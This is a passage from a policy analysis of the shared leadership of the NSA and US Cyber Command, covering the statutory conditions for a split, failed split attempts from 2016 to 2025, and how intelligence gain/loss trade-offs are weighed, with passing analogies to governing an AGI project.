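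Intelligence officers are supposed to report what they find and stay out of policy, so that their preferences don't bias their reports. The head of both the NSA and Cyber Command can't easily follow that rule, because his job at Cyber Command includes proposing operations. If he tells the President that a group of foreign hackers is dangerous and that Cyber Command should shut it down, he supplies both the evidence and the plan, and he will probably be the main source on whether the plan worked. Anyone who disagrees may need evidence that he can keep secret. The article argued that the President should hear from independent advisers, preferably ones who disagree, and that some delay was worthwhile because the United States gains so much from the internet.

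Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, also thought the shared commander had made the NSA too powerful. In *It's Time to Break Up the NSA* (2014), he blamed the agency for putting surveillance ahead of security. He proposed moving its elite hackers to a fully separate Cyber Command and its surveillance of Americans to the FBI, leaving an NSA that put defense first. He described this as not far from what the Review Group had recommended, but the group wanted to keep foreign intelligence together at the NSA. Schneier's plan would shrink the NSA, but it would put the hackers who spy on foreign networks and those who attack them under one military commander at Cyber Command, recreating the combination that The Cipher Brief wanted to end.

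The defenders reply that the officer needs approval from above for major operations and that the law keeps his two sets of powers separate. He also isn't the President's only source on foreign hackers, because the CIA and the FBI have their own information. They add that a separate commander for Cyber Command would not have prevented the surveillance that caused the outcry in 2013, because the NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk years before Cyber Command opened.

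These replies work well against the claim that the dual hat caused the NSA's abuses, but less well against the worry about advice. The Cipher Brief article gave no case of an officer using the combined post to mislead a President, but outsiders would struggle to detect one. After a split, the NSA director would still have the intelligence and a large say over what stays secret, but no operations of his own to promote. Cyber Command's leader would have to justify an attack with intelligence that someone else had collected, and the NSA director could tell the President that the attack was a bad idea. The leader of an AGI project could be in the same position as today's dual-hatted officer, because he could know more than anyone else about what the system can do and also want to use it.

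Two leaders would not automatically be independent, however. Both would work for the Secretary of Defense, who could press them to agree before either spoke to the President. If Cyber Command relied on the NSA's people and tools, its leader might also hesitate to contradict the NSA director in public. Separate leaders would be enough to give the President a second opinion, but that opinion would be worth more if Cyber Command could operate without the NSA's help.

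## The conditions Congress set for a split, and the attempts to make one

Congress has taken a position between the defenders and critics of the dual hat. Since December 2016, the law has allowed the NSA and Cyber Command to have separate leaders only if the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first certify that Cyber Command can manage without a shared leader. Obama and officials in both Trump administrations pursued a split, but none of their attempts reached certification.

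### What led to the law

Obama came close to ending the dual hat in late 2013, a few months after Snowden's leaks. The Washington Post later reported that Alexander and other senior officials talked him out of it by arguing that an NSA with its own director might withhold resources from Cyber Command. In December 2013 the White House announced that one officer would continue to lead both organizations.

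The idea of a split came back in 2016, partly because of the complaints about Rogers and the campaign against the Islamic State. This time John McCain, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, opposed it, though he wanted a stronger Cyber Command. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that McCain had planned to use the yearly defense bill to make the command independent of US Strategic Command, although the wording that did so came from the House. At a hearing that September, he warned the administration against rushing to separate the two jobs in its last months. He said he would oppose any nominee for NSA director whom the President had not also nominated to lead Cyber Command.

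This threat was serious because the Senate confirms both officials, but it would have lasted only as long as McCain was there to carry it out, and a law would last longer. According to Chesney, members of both Armed Services Committees feared that a hasty split would leave the country with a Cyber Command "not quite ready for prime time". They added conditions for a split to the fiscal year 2017 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The same act required Cyber Command's promotion, which made it independent of Strategic Command, but the conditions made it harder to separate its leadership from the NSA's.

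Obama signed the act on December 23, 2016, but objected to the conditions. In a statement quoted by ExecutiveGov, he called them "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens" and said that the speed of cyber threats required agility in organizing the country's defenses. His objection had some merit, since Presidents normally decide how to arrange military commands. But Congress was also reasonable to want more than his assurance that the command was ready, because he had four weeks left in office and Trump's officials would have had to carry out whatever he started.

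### What the 2016 law requires

Section 1642 of the act prohibits the Secretary of Defense from ending the dual hat until he and the Chairman have done three things and jointly certified the results to Congress. They must assess the arrangement together, including its military and intelligence benefits, how much Cyber Command depends on the NSA, and whether each organization could do its job independently. They must also find that six specific conditions hold, and conclude that a split would not create risks to Cyber Command's military effectiveness that are "unacceptable" to US national security interests.

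The word "unacceptable" allows for some risk. A Secretary could accept six months of slower operations in exchange for a better arrangement, and the Chairman could disagree on the same evidence. The test also covers only the risks of splitting, so any harm done by the dual hat itself would help a Secretary meet it only by making him more willing to accept some disruption.

The six conditions, which Chesney reproduces in full, rely on words such as "robust" and "sufficient" and contain no numbers. Their meaning is fairly clear, though, and it isn't hard to think of evidence that would satisfy each one:

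1. Both organizations need infrastructure that meets their own needs, such as servers, networks and hidden routes to foreign targets. Cyber Command would probably pass if it could lose the use of the NSA's systems for a month and keep operating.
2. The military needs working systems for planning and commanding cyber operations and for "deconflicting" them, which means keeping teams out of each other's way. If an NSA team and a Cyber Command team were inside the same foreign server, a procedure would have to exist for finding this out and deciding who goes first.
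3. The tools and weapons have to be good enough to achieve the effects that commanders need. If a war plan involves shutting down an air-defense radar, Cyber Command should have code that has already worked on a copy of that radar.
4. Cyber operations need the support of intelligence collection and "operational preparation of the environment", a military term for getting into a network and mapping it before anyone decides to attack. The wording doesn't require Cyber Command to own these capabilities, so a Secretary could argue that a firm agreement with the NSA was enough.
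5. Operators need places to train, test their tools and rehearse missions. Practice networks that imitate foreign ones would count.
6. The Cyber Mission Force, the name for the command's 133 teams, has to reach full operational capability, meaning that the teams have the people and training for their assigned missions.

The conditions in Section 1642 mostly describe a Cyber Command that could stand alone, but a President must meet them even to separate only the leaders, as Obama proposed. A command separated in this way would have less need for its own servers and tools than one split completely from the NSA.

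### A higher bar in 2019

Only the sixth condition had something close to a yes-or-no answer, and the teams met it in 2018. Congress rewrote the third and sixth conditions in late 2019, in section 1636 of the fiscal 2020 NDAA.

Under the new sixth condition, the teams must also have "demonstrated the capacity" to carry out the Department's cyber missions. The law lists three: disrupting and deterring foreign hackers at the national level, defending the Department's own networks, and supporting other military commands, including by attacking an enemy's military equipment. The addition is reasonable because full operational capability mostly measured whether the teams had enough trained people, and a fully staffed team can still be bad at its job. Doubts about readiness persisted into early 2026, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting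 Off NSA* described the readiness of the command's forces as a major concern on which leaders and experts agreed.

The change to the third condition was probably more demanding. The 2016 version mentioned tools and weapons. The 2019 version added "accesses", meaning ways into foreign networks, and required Cyber Command to be able to acquire or develop all three. The command could perhaps have met the old condition with borrowed access, but now it must be able to get its own, which it has historically relied on the NSA for.

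This gives the officer who holds both jobs some influence over whether a split can happen, because he helps decide whether Cyber Command builds its own access or borrows the NSA's. Even if he chose to share only to save money, he would delay the command in meeting the third condition.

Congress has pushed against this tendency by strengthening the command directly. A 2022 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, requires a new office inside Cyber Command to build and manage the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the command's main set of tools, sensors and systems. The armed services had been running these programs, and the Department must transfer them to the office by December 2027. The law names the NSA's Capabilities Directorate as a possible source of experts for the office, so even this step toward independence may rely partly on the NSA. A 2023 law requires the services to train people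 fully before assigning them to Cyber Command's units, which suggests that some had been arriving without the skills they needed.

The fiscal 2018 NDAA also required one report on progress toward the conditions, and the 2019 law added briefings twice a year from the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence on how the NSA and Cyber Command were working together. In December 2020, just after an attempted split surprised Congress, Chesney argued that lawmakers should have required far more frequent briefings and documents on each condition. That seems right, because a committee that hears about readiness only occasionally will struggle to tell whether a sudden certification is honest.

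### What the conditions do not test

All six conditions concern the ability to carry out operations. None addresses whether one person has too much power, whether a general should run an agency that can affect Americans' privacy, or whether the President is getting independent advice. If Cyber Command's leader misled the President about a foreign threat, that would have no bearing on whether the conditions were met. The President could dismiss an officer who abused the combined post, but the Secretary couldn't lawfully separate the two jobs until Cyber Command met the conditions.

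The law gives somewhat more attention to harm to the NSA. The first condition covers the agency's infrastructure as well as the command's, and the joint assessment must consider the intelligence benefits of the dual hat. But the final test of "unacceptable" risk mentions only Cyber Command. The Director of National Intelligence, who would care most about lost intelligence, takes part in the briefings but doesn't sign the certification. A split that helped Cyber Command but harmed the NSA could therefore be certified, although a sensible Secretary would presumably try to avoid one.

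The most likely explanation is that Armed Services Committee members were responding to an immediate worry about a weak Cyber Command rather than trying to settle every argument about the dual hat. Congress could also deal with privacy through surveillance law, which applies to the NSA whoever leads it. It has no equally obvious way to deal with the concentration of power, which comes from the combination of jobs that section 1642 protects.

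The Secretary and the Chairman can each block a split by not signing, which is an unusual power for an adviser like the Chairman. Neither has to explain a refusal. The law sets no deadline for their decision, and if both do nothing, one officer keeps both jobs.

Congress could instead have made the dual hat expire after, say, five years unless the Secretary and the Chairman certified that Cyber Command still needed it. They would have looked at much the same evidence, but doing nothing would have produced a split. The argument for the actual law is that a bad split could weaken the country during a crisis, whereas another year of the dual hat would probably do little harm. That argument is fairly strong for any single year, but it can be repeated every year, as it has been so far.

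The conditions are also weaker than they look, because no outside body has to check the certification. If the Secretary and the Chairman both wanted a split, they could sign the certification at any time, and Congress would have to object afterward or refuse to confirm the new leaders. So the law protects the dual hat mainly by requiring two people to agree before it ends. An AGI project that put intelligence and operations under one leader "until it is safe to separate them" would face a similar choice, and what happens if nobody acts might matter more than the list of conditions.

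### The promotion of 2017 and the attempt of December 2020

The first occasion for a split under the new law came in August 2017, when Trump ordered Cyber Command's promotion. In the same memorandum, which the U.S. Code reprints, he told Defense Secretary Mattis to work with the Director of National Intelligence on a recommendation about the command's future relationship with the NSA, with a plan "as appropriate". Mattis made no decision, so the promotion went ahead without a split. Section 1642 was hardly tested, because nobody asked for a certification. But the next administration official to try for a split could no longer use the promotion as a convenient occasion for it.

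That attempt came at the end of Trump's first term. Trump had lost the November 2020 election and replaced his Secretary of Defense with an acting one, Christopher Miller. Chesney recounts that by mid-December, reporters had learned that Miller had sent General Mark Milley, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a proposal to end the dual hat. Representative Adam Smith, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, wrote to Miller and Milley on December 18 to express "profound concern" that the Department was acting without consulting Congress or meeting the legal conditions. Defense One reported the next day that Miller had not formally approved the proposal but seemed almost certain to do so.

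The split then depended on Milley, who did not provide the certification. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* later said that "military brass" had rebuffed Trump. The dual hat was still in place when the administration left office in January 2021.

The requirement for a second signature, from the Chairman, stopped the split. Miller had been in the job for less than six weeks and apparently favored the split, so he would probably have gone ahead if the law had required only the Secretary's approval. The Chairman was a better check because he had been in office for more than a year and did not owe his position to the change of Secretary. But the President also chooses the Chairman and can remove him, so a President with more time could look for two officials willing to sign.

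Neither Miller nor Milley published an assessment of whether Cyber Command met the six conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed on tools, training or anything else. Milley may have doubted the command's readiness, or he may have thought that the last month of a presidency was a bad time to reorganize. The law would have let him stop the split for either reason.

A signed order might also have done limited damage. Chesney thought Joe Biden's incoming administration could probably have suspended a split before much had happened. It takes time to appoint a new leader and longer to divide staff and equipment, so an order issued weeks before an inauguration is fairly easy to undo. The Biden administration then commissioned the Dunford review and kept one leader for both organizations.

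### The plan of 2024 and the estimate of six years

After Trump won the 2024 election, advisers on his transition team looked again at ending the dual hat, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Project 2025, a conservative policy blueprint for a second Trump term, also called for a split. Pete Hegseth, who became Secretary of Defense, promised to end the long debate.

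After Trump dismissed Haugh in April 2025, the administration planned to appoint a new deputy director of the NSA and then examine the dual hat. If it kept the arrangement, it would nominate an officer for both jobs. Otherwise, it would choose a new commander for Cyber Command and give the NSA its first civilian director. The Review Group had proposed both separate leaders and a civilian NSA director in 2013.

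MeriTalk reported that Representatives Don Bacon, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, promised to fight any split. Bacon said that the Armed Services Committees of both chambers were "strongly opposed to ending the dual-hat relationship". An opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2025 called the arrangement "paramount" in decisions about Haugh's successor. These statements went further than the 2016 law, which was based on the assumption that a split may one day be safe. Mark Warner stayed closer to the law, saying that clear criteria had to be met before anyone could consider a split.

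By September 2025 the administration had dropped the idea, according to The Record, which cited two people familiar with the matter and a current official, all unnamed. They said that Hegseth, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser, had each concluded that a split would take up to three years and that fully rebuilding the two organizations would take another three. The administration had also been pleased with Hartman's work as acting head of both.

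There was apparently no presidential memorandum. A White House official told the site that the administration had made no long-term decision. Hegseth had told senators in June that the administration was keeping the status quo, but added that "we reserve the right to review".

The estimate of three years plus three came from anonymous sources, and no published study shows who calculated it or what work it covers. The reference to rebuilding the organizations suggests that officials were thinking of a full division of people, buildings and tools. They almost certainly weren't estimating the time needed to appoint a second leader, which would take one nomination and one confirmation. The estimate is therefore a reasonable objection to a full division, but a poor one to appointing separate leaders who continue to share those resources.

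It is also hard to reconcile with Nakasone's statement that the two organizations had come to share less infrastructure, which might be expected to make a split quicker. Perhaps the things they still shared were the hardest to divide, such as operators who work under both sets of authorities and access to targets that both need. Officials who had lost interest in a split may also have accepted a pessimistic figure without much argument.

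The NSA's recent history makes the figure more believable. About a decade ago, the agency tried to merge its offensive and defensive parts in a reorganization called NSA21. Matishak reports that current and former officials still get angry about it and consider it a failure that caused bureaucratic confusion. A later plan to consolidate the agency's offices, EVO25, began around the start of Trump's second term and was abandoned. Splitting the NSA from Cyber Command would be harder than either, since the two organizations have different legal powers and share some staff.

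Six years is also longer than a presidential term. A President who began a full division would bear most of the disruption and might leave before seeing any benefit, and a successor could stop the work halfway. Each administration therefore has a reason to leave the job to the next, even if it thinks a split would be better in the long run. This may do more than section 1642 to explain why the dual hat has survived. The reported reasons for giving up in 2025 were time and effort, and nothing in the accounts suggests that Hegseth and Caine tried to certify that the conditions had been met. Caine would probably have been reluctant to do so, since he had written in support of a single leader.

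### What section 1508 protects

Some members of Congress wanted another safeguard against a split even as the administration was losing interest in one. On July 31, 2025, Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 2607* (2025). Its only provision would have barred the Department of Defense from using its fiscal 2026 funds to "modify, reorganize, or otherwise change" the commander's responsibilities, authorities or command structure from those in effect on June 1, 2025.

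A softer version became section 1508 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025. It prohibits the use of funds to "reduce or diminish" the commander's "responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight", according to text quoted by The Record. It drops the phrase "command structure" and no longer restricts changes that give the commander more power. *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* (2025), by the law firm Akin Gump, also describes an exception for limited adjustments that do not weaken Cyber Command's operations, provided the Department gives Congress at least 30 days' written notice.

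Summaries of the section differ on what it does. The Record reported that it "effectively preserves" the dual hat, and Akin Gump said that it aims to protect the arrangement. Two summaries from Congress are narrower, and neither mentions the NSA in connection with the section. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology* says that the act restricts changes to the commander's authorities unless specific conditions are met. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says that the section prohibits using funds to modify those authorities.

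The narrower reading seems better. The commander's powers listed in the U.S. Code include conducting cyber operations, training forces, preparing budgets and setting requirements, but not running the NSA. A President could therefore appoint someone else as the agency's director and leave all the listed powers intact. Congress also knew how to protect the dual hat by name, having done so in 2016.

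There is a reasonable argument that section 1508 covers a split. Hartman was running both organizations on June 1, 2025, the baseline date. A commander who could no longer give orders to the NSA would have less influence than Hartman had that day, and a lawyer might call this a loss of "organizational oversight". The phrase is vague enough that a Secretary planning a split would have to take the objection seriously, and the notice requirement would give Congress a month to raise it. But section 1508 is best understood as protecting Cyber Command from being weakened, and it protects the dual hat only incidentally. Section 1642 is the provision that prohibits a split without a certification.

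Section 1508 is also temporary. It applies to money for fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, and the Department normally has to commit its money for staff and headquarters within the year. The restriction therefore has little force left unless Congress renews it. Congress's next chance to do so is the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The Armed Services Committees sent both versions, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to their full chambers on June 15, 2026. Section 1642 has no expiry date, so it doesn't need to be renewed.

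Section 1501 of the 2025 act may matter more in the long run. Akin Gump reports that it gives the commander direct control over planning and budgeting for the Cyber Mission Force, including the power to prepare separate budget requests for Congress. This control makes it easier for Cyber Command to buy its own tools, which is part of what the third condition requires. So although the act was meant to protect the dual hat, it also made Cyber Command slightly more able to operate without it.

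### Since Rudd took over

Trump formally nominated Rudd for both jobs on the day he signed the act, which settled the matter for the time being. Rudd had promised senators that he would keep assessing the dual hat, and after taking office he defended it. In his 2026 posture statement, published by U.S. Cyber Command, he said the close relationship produced "unity of effort" and strengthened the military, the intelligence agencies and the country.

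Rudd may still have kept his promise, since an honest assessment could favor the dual hat. Section 1642 gives his assessment no formal role. The Secretary and the Chairman would have to do their own before a split, although they would presumably get much of their information from him.

Matishak reports that it was unclear how the reorganization Rudd announced at the NSA in September 2026 would affect the agency's ties to Cyber Command. The agency expected to put Tailored Access Operations, its recently revived elite hacking group, under the new mission center for global intelligence, and to give combat support its own center. If Cyber Command wants access that the hackers have obtained, its request may now have to pass between centers with different chiefs and priorities. Because Rudd leads both organizations, he can settle a dispute between the centers. If the two had separate leaders, the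 NSA director could refuse Cyber Command's request.

A former NSA official told Matishak that the five centers should be fully operational by January 2027. Until then, it would be hard to say with much confidence what the NSA provides to Cyber Command or how much the command would lose in a split.

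## Who decides when spying and attacking conflict

Defenders and critics of the dual hat disagree about who should make intelligence gain/loss decisions, in which an attack could cause the NSA to lose a source. Defenders think one leader will weigh intelligence against operations better than two who have to argue before a superior. Critics think one leader can quietly favor one side.

The conflict between spying and attacking is older than computers. An army that has decoded an enemy's shipping schedule can sink the ships, but the enemy may then change its codes. The army can reduce that risk by first flying a reconnaissance plane over the ships, so that the enemy thinks the plane found them. Chesney's *Should NSA and CYBERCOM Split?* (2017), an article for the national security site Lawfare, argues that such workarounds are scarcer in computer networks and that the conflict probably comes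 up more often there, because spying and attacking often rely on the same access.

### A worked example

Suppose the NSA has secretly entered a server that an enemy army uses to run its supply convoys. In made-up numbers, each month of reading the server is worth 10 points, and the NSA expects its access to last another eight months, for a total of 80. Cyber Command wants to wipe the server on the eve of a battle, which would be worth 50 points. The enemy would then rebuild it with better security, and the NSA would have a one in four chance of getting straight back in. So on average the NSA would lose three quarters of the 80 points, or 60.

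Someone who cares equally about both missions should leave the server alone, because 60 is more than 50. Other people would weigh the missions differently:

| Weight on operations / intelligence | Weighted gain from attacking | Weighted loss of intelligence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% | 20 | 36 | Leave it alone |
| 50% / 50% | 25 | 30 | Leave it alone |
| 55% / 45% | 27.5 | 27 | Attack, narrowly |
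| 70% / 30% | 35 | 18 | Attack |

The choice changes when the weight on operations reaches about 55%. Two sensible officers could therefore agree on every fact and still choose differently, and nobody could tell from this one decision whether either was biased.

The forecasts matter as much as the weights. If the access would last only five months, the attack would lose 37.5 points, and the even-handed officer should go ahead. But the NSA makes that forecast, and it has a reason to be optimistic about its own sources, as Cyber Command does about its attack.

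A slow decision also tends to favor collection, even if nobody involved prefers it. The NSA can keep reading the server while everyone argues, and once the battle is over, wiping the server might be worth only 10 points. The even-handed officer should then leave it alone under either forecast.

### The same decision under one leader and under two

Under the dual hat, the NSA and Cyber Command staffs both make their case to the leader they share. If he orders the attack, the analysts who objected can reach the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security or the Director of National Intelligence only by going over his head. The planners have the same problem if he refuses. The Secretary of Defense will usually hear the losing side's case only if the shared leader passes it on.

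With separate leaders, the NSA director could object as the commander's equal. If they couldn't agree, the commander could go to the Secretary, and the director could reach the Secretary through the Under Secretary and also alert the Director of National Intelligence. Major General James Keffer, then Cyber Command's chief of staff, said in The Cipher Brief's *Disentangling the NSA and Cyber Command* that because both organizations report to the Secretary, there is a process for raising conflicts up the chain of command. If the Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence still disagreed, the dispute could go to the National Security Council and then to the President.

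The second arrangement guarantees the losing side a hearing, but the Secretary would know much less about the server than the people arguing over it, and both sides would have reason to exaggerate. One leader can question both staffs and do it faster. Chesney writes that, in theory, a shared leader also favors neither organization and is the person most likely to understand both missions.

The weakness of having one leader is that his superiors may not notice if he favors spying over attacking, or the reverse. In the example, an officer who put 60% of the weight on intelligence would not attack the server, and the Secretary might never learn that an attack had been possible. With two leaders, the head of Cyber Command would have a strong reason to tell the Secretary.

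Other agencies can object under either arrangement. Chesney (2018) pointed out in *Should Interagency Vetting of Defense Department Cyber Operations Be Reduced?* that the dual hat has never been the only way to settle these conflicts. A 2012 presidential directive required the military to consult other agencies about cyber operations outside its own networks, and in the best-documented case that process mattered more than the dual hat.

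### The complaint against Admiral Rogers

That case comes from the war against the Islamic State, which used the internet to recruit, spread propaganda and direct attacks. By May 2016 Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter had ordered Cyber Command to disrupt this activity. Orders from that month, collected in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle 2018), created a task force to damage the group's networks, computers and phones. Nakasone, who then ran Army Cyber Command, led the task force. The orders required it to coordinate with other military commands and with an intelligence organization whose name the government has blacked out.

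By July, Pentagon leaders were frustrated. The Washington Post reported, in a passage Chesney quotes, that Cyber Command was still finding the right staff and lacked malware suited to a terrorist group because it had prepared to fight states. In September the Post reported another explanation, that Rogers favored the NSA's collection over Cyber Command's operations. A senior military official said that, "whether or not it's true", Carter and his top aides had come to think the NSA was winning out at the expense of the war effort.

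In October 2016 Carter and James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, recommended that Obama remove Rogers, according to a Post story reprinted by the Valley News. The officials who described the recommendation, all unnamed, gave several reasons for it:

- Carter was unimpressed with the campaign against the Islamic State, which had only just begun to disrupt the group's networks.
- Investigators had found two major thefts of hacking tools by people who worked in the NSA's elite hacking unit, at least one of which continued after Rogers took over.
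- NSA staff complained that Rogers was aloof and often absent.
- Clapper mainly wanted separate leaders and a civilian in charge of the NSA.

Clapper may not have pressed very hard for Rogers's removal. Government Executive (2017) reported that he did not strongly advocate it and that his goal was to split the NSA from Cyber Command. FCW's *NSA chief in the crosshairs* (2016) also described mixed motives for the removal, including a wish to make a split easier, since Rogers had resisted one. Representative Devin Nunes, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, defended Rogers in a letter to Clapper and Defense Secretary Ash Carter, praising his "professionalism, expertise, and deckplate leadership" and asking them for a full explanation. Obama left office without removing Rogers.

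So the recommendation is weak evidence that Rogers made bad gain/loss decisions. Two officials wanted him removed for partly different reasons, and stolen tools and poor morale would have been serious problems even for an NSA director with no role at Cyber Command.

Carter's own account, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2017, is better evidence. He wrote that he was "largely disappointed" in Cyber Command and that it never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques against the group. When the command did have a tool that worked, he wrote, intelligence agencies would delay its use or try to block it to protect their collection. Carter said he would have understood this if the collection had been giving the military a steady stream of intelligence it could act on, but it wasn't.

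In terms of the example, Carter thought the server was worth much less than 10 points a month. He was well placed to judge what reached the military, but less able to judge what the same sources gave the CIA or the FBI. He blamed the intelligence community in general and did not name Rogers or the NSA in that passage. His first complaint was that Cyber Command had few good weapons, which left little for the intelligence community to block.

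Carter's complaint is also puzzling because, as Secretary of Defense, he had authority over Rogers in both jobs and could have overruled him. Perhaps Carter heard about the blocked operations too late, which would support the critics' worry that a shared leader can keep a dispute hidden. Or perhaps much of the resistance came from agencies outside the Pentagon, which Carter could not command and which would still have objected if the two jobs had been split. His account doesn't settle this, but the records of the campaign's largest operation give some support to the second explanation.

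### Operation Glowing Symphony

Operation Glowing Symphony aimed to stop the Islamic State from making and distributing propaganda online. Martelle dates its concept of operations to September 12, 2016, and its authorization to November 8. The National Security Archive, a research group, obtained the military's own reviews of the operation under the Freedom of Information Act and published them in 2020 with many passages blacked out.

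The most useful source is U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, which describes how the plan was approved. Cyber Command sent the plan to other agencies, and some of them formally objected, or "non-concurred". Senior leaders met and resolved only some of the objections. Rogers, as commander, then took the rest to Carter. National Security Council committees met, first of deputies and then of cabinet members, and the planners changed the operation before Carter approved it.

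The government has blacked out which agencies objected and why. But Chesney quotes a Post report from May 2017 that probably describes the same dispute. The Islamic State used commercial servers in many countries, including US allies in Europe, and the military planned to act on them without telling those countries. The CIA, the State Department and the FBI feared this would damage cooperation on intelligence and law enforcement. The National Security Council took weeks to deal with the issue.

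The dual hat is supposed to settle a different kind of conflict. One leader can choose between the NSA's collection and Cyber Command's attack, but he can't decide for the State Department how angry an ally will be. Defenders also say that one of the main benefits of a shared leader is keeping disputes away from the Secretary and the National Security Council, but this dispute reached both. They could fairly reply that with a separate NSA director, one more agency might have objected.

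The records don't fit the simplest version of the complaint against Rogers very well. If he had been determined to protect collection, he could have let the other agencies' objections stand, but he took them to the Secretary. However, he was under pressure from Carter by then, and he may have been more protective of the NSA's sources in smaller operations that left no public record.

The delay hurt the operation, but it is hard to say how much. U.S. Cyber Command wrote in one part of its assessment that the agencies resolved their objections without losing the timing needed for the desired effect. But in an appendix, it wrote that the time spent negotiating had prevented it from doing something "as originally designed", with the key words redacted. The command had coordinated the operation with the ground assault on Mosul, which began in October, so the lost weeks may well have mattered.

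Each strike also required heavy paperwork: a written assessment of the intelligence the government might gain or lose, a legal review, a study of the political and military consequences, and a plan. Vavra (2020), in *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*, quotes one briefer's view that the procedures for avoiding clashes with other agencies "were too immature to execute". The military could improve those procedures whether or not the NSA and Cyber Command shared a leader.

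The operation also shows that an attack can produce intelligence as well as destroy it. According to Vavra, Cyber Command collected terabytes of data from the group's servers, more than it was ready to store and process. Martelle describes another operation in which the military disrupted communications from an Islamic State headquarters in Iraq. The group's leaders moved to backup command posts, which revealed their locations, and the military then ordered strikes. In the worked example, if wiping the server exposed a second one worth 30 points, the net loss of intelligence would be only 30 points, and the even-handed officer should approve the attack.

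### Whether Rogers was right

Chesney thought Rogers may well have been right to give collection so much weight. He cited a New York Times report from June 2017 in which American officials called the results of cyberattacks on the Islamic State a consistent disappointment. The group's recruitment and communications hubs reappeared almost as quickly as the military took them down. If an enemy can replace a server in a few days, wiping it achieves little and is usually not worth losing months of intelligence.

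U.S. Cyber Command was more positive about Glowing Symphony. It concluded that the operation had "imposed time and resource costs" on the Islamic State's media and rated its own execution a success, but acknowledged that the full effect was hard to assess. Martelle adds outside evidence from Audrey Alexander, a George Washington University researcher who tracked English-language extremist activity on Twitter. That activity fluctuated through 2016, then dropped sharply in November and had not recovered when the study ended in April 2017. The timing is consistent with an effect from Glowing Symphony, but the Islamic State was also losing territory in those months, which could have caused the drop.

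Chesney's argument is reasonable, but it relies on the attacks that went ahead. The attacks that intelligence agencies blocked might have worked better, particularly if the agencies most closely guarded their access to the most important targets. Carter's point about the poor intelligence is also compatible with the Times report. Perhaps neither the attacks nor the collection achieved much, in which case Rogers's choices mattered less than either side thought.

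### The opposite complaint

Ten years later, in January 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee raised the reverse problem with Rudd. In written question 66, it asked for his views on Cyber Command "often" getting access to targets from the NSA and using that access in ways that ruin its value for national intelligence. Rudd called gain/loss decisions one of the most critical responsibilities of the shared leader. He promised a rigorous process that would fully weigh the risk to collection, and said he would give the nation's leaders "informed options".

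Question 67 is garbled, but it seems to concern the older complaint that objections from intelligence officials hold back Cyber Command's operations. Rudd replied that these trade-offs between intelligence and operations were one of the main reasons to have a shared leader. He wrote that the point was for a single leader to make an informed decision about risk for the whole nation, rather than "one organization winning an argument over the other". He would rely on experts from both organizations.

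These answers are sensible, but they give senators little to check, because a leader who always favored collection or always favored attack could have written the same ones. Rudd did not say whether either complaint was true, how often such conflicts arose or what would make him give up a source, though as a nominee he may not have known the cases. He also left it slightly unclear who decides, since he said in the first answer that he would offer options to the nation's leaders and in the second that he would decide himself.

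Complaints from both sides don't show that the shared leader is getting the balance about right. The complaints are ten years apart and may describe different officers with different habits. Rogers was a career codebreaker, and Cyber Command had far more ability to attack by 2026 than it did in 2016. One officer could also make both mistakes, by giving up a valuable source for a minor attack in one case and protecting a useless source in another.

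In 2018 the Trump administration replaced the directive on consulting other agencies with the quicker approval process that Hartman later praised to senators. Just before that, Chesney had warned that weakening the outside review and splitting the two jobs would together risk shifting the balance too far from collection toward disruption. The government has made only the first change. If other agencies now have less chance to object, more depends on how the shared leader weighs the two missions, and complaints that Cyber Command uses up the NSA's sources would be unsurprising.

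### Judging decisions that stay secret

Congress has tried to find out how well these decisions are made. Shortly before the fiscal 2021 NDAA became law, Chesney wrote that Section 1732 called for a Defense Department study of how the military plans cyber operations and avoids clashes between them, including "intelligence gain-loss decisions made by Cyber Command". C4ISRNET's *Senate wants more clarity on cyber ops* (2020) reports that the Senate's earlier draft set a deadline of November 2021. Under that draft, the study would assess whether these decisions were well informed and timely, whether the right officials held the necessary authority, and whether intelligence collection met Cyber Command's needs.

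The draft was better suited to testing the complaint against Rogers than the one senators later raised with Rudd. Nothing in C4ISRNET's list covers whether Cyber Command's operations were causing the NSA to lose too many sources. Even a prompt, well-informed decision can be wrong if the person making it gives one mission too much weight.

A better study would use the written gain/loss assessments, which Cyber Command was already preparing for each strike in 2016. Reviewers could compare what each side predicted with what happened, and count how often the leader sided with each. The comparison would be imperfect, because nobody can observe the intelligence that a destroyed source would have supplied. But across a hundred decisions, reviewers could probably tell whether the NSA routinely overestimated how long its access would last, or whether attacks achieved less than Cyber Command promised.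 They would need access to highly classified records and should not work for the officer whose decisions they were judging. An AGI project could set up the same kind of review from the start by requiring its staff to record the expected gains and losses before the leader decides.

Without such a review, the public has complaints from people who lost arguments, assurances from people who held or wanted the job, and a few heavily censored records of one unusually large operation. Chesney wrote in 2020 that it was nearly impossible for an outsider to form a strong opinion on how to weigh the arguments over a split. That still seems right for gain/loss decisions. The campaign against the Islamic State is good evidence that some disputes still reach the Secretary and the National Security Council under a shared leader, but it can't show whether two leaders would have chosen better.

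## Oversight and political control of a combined post

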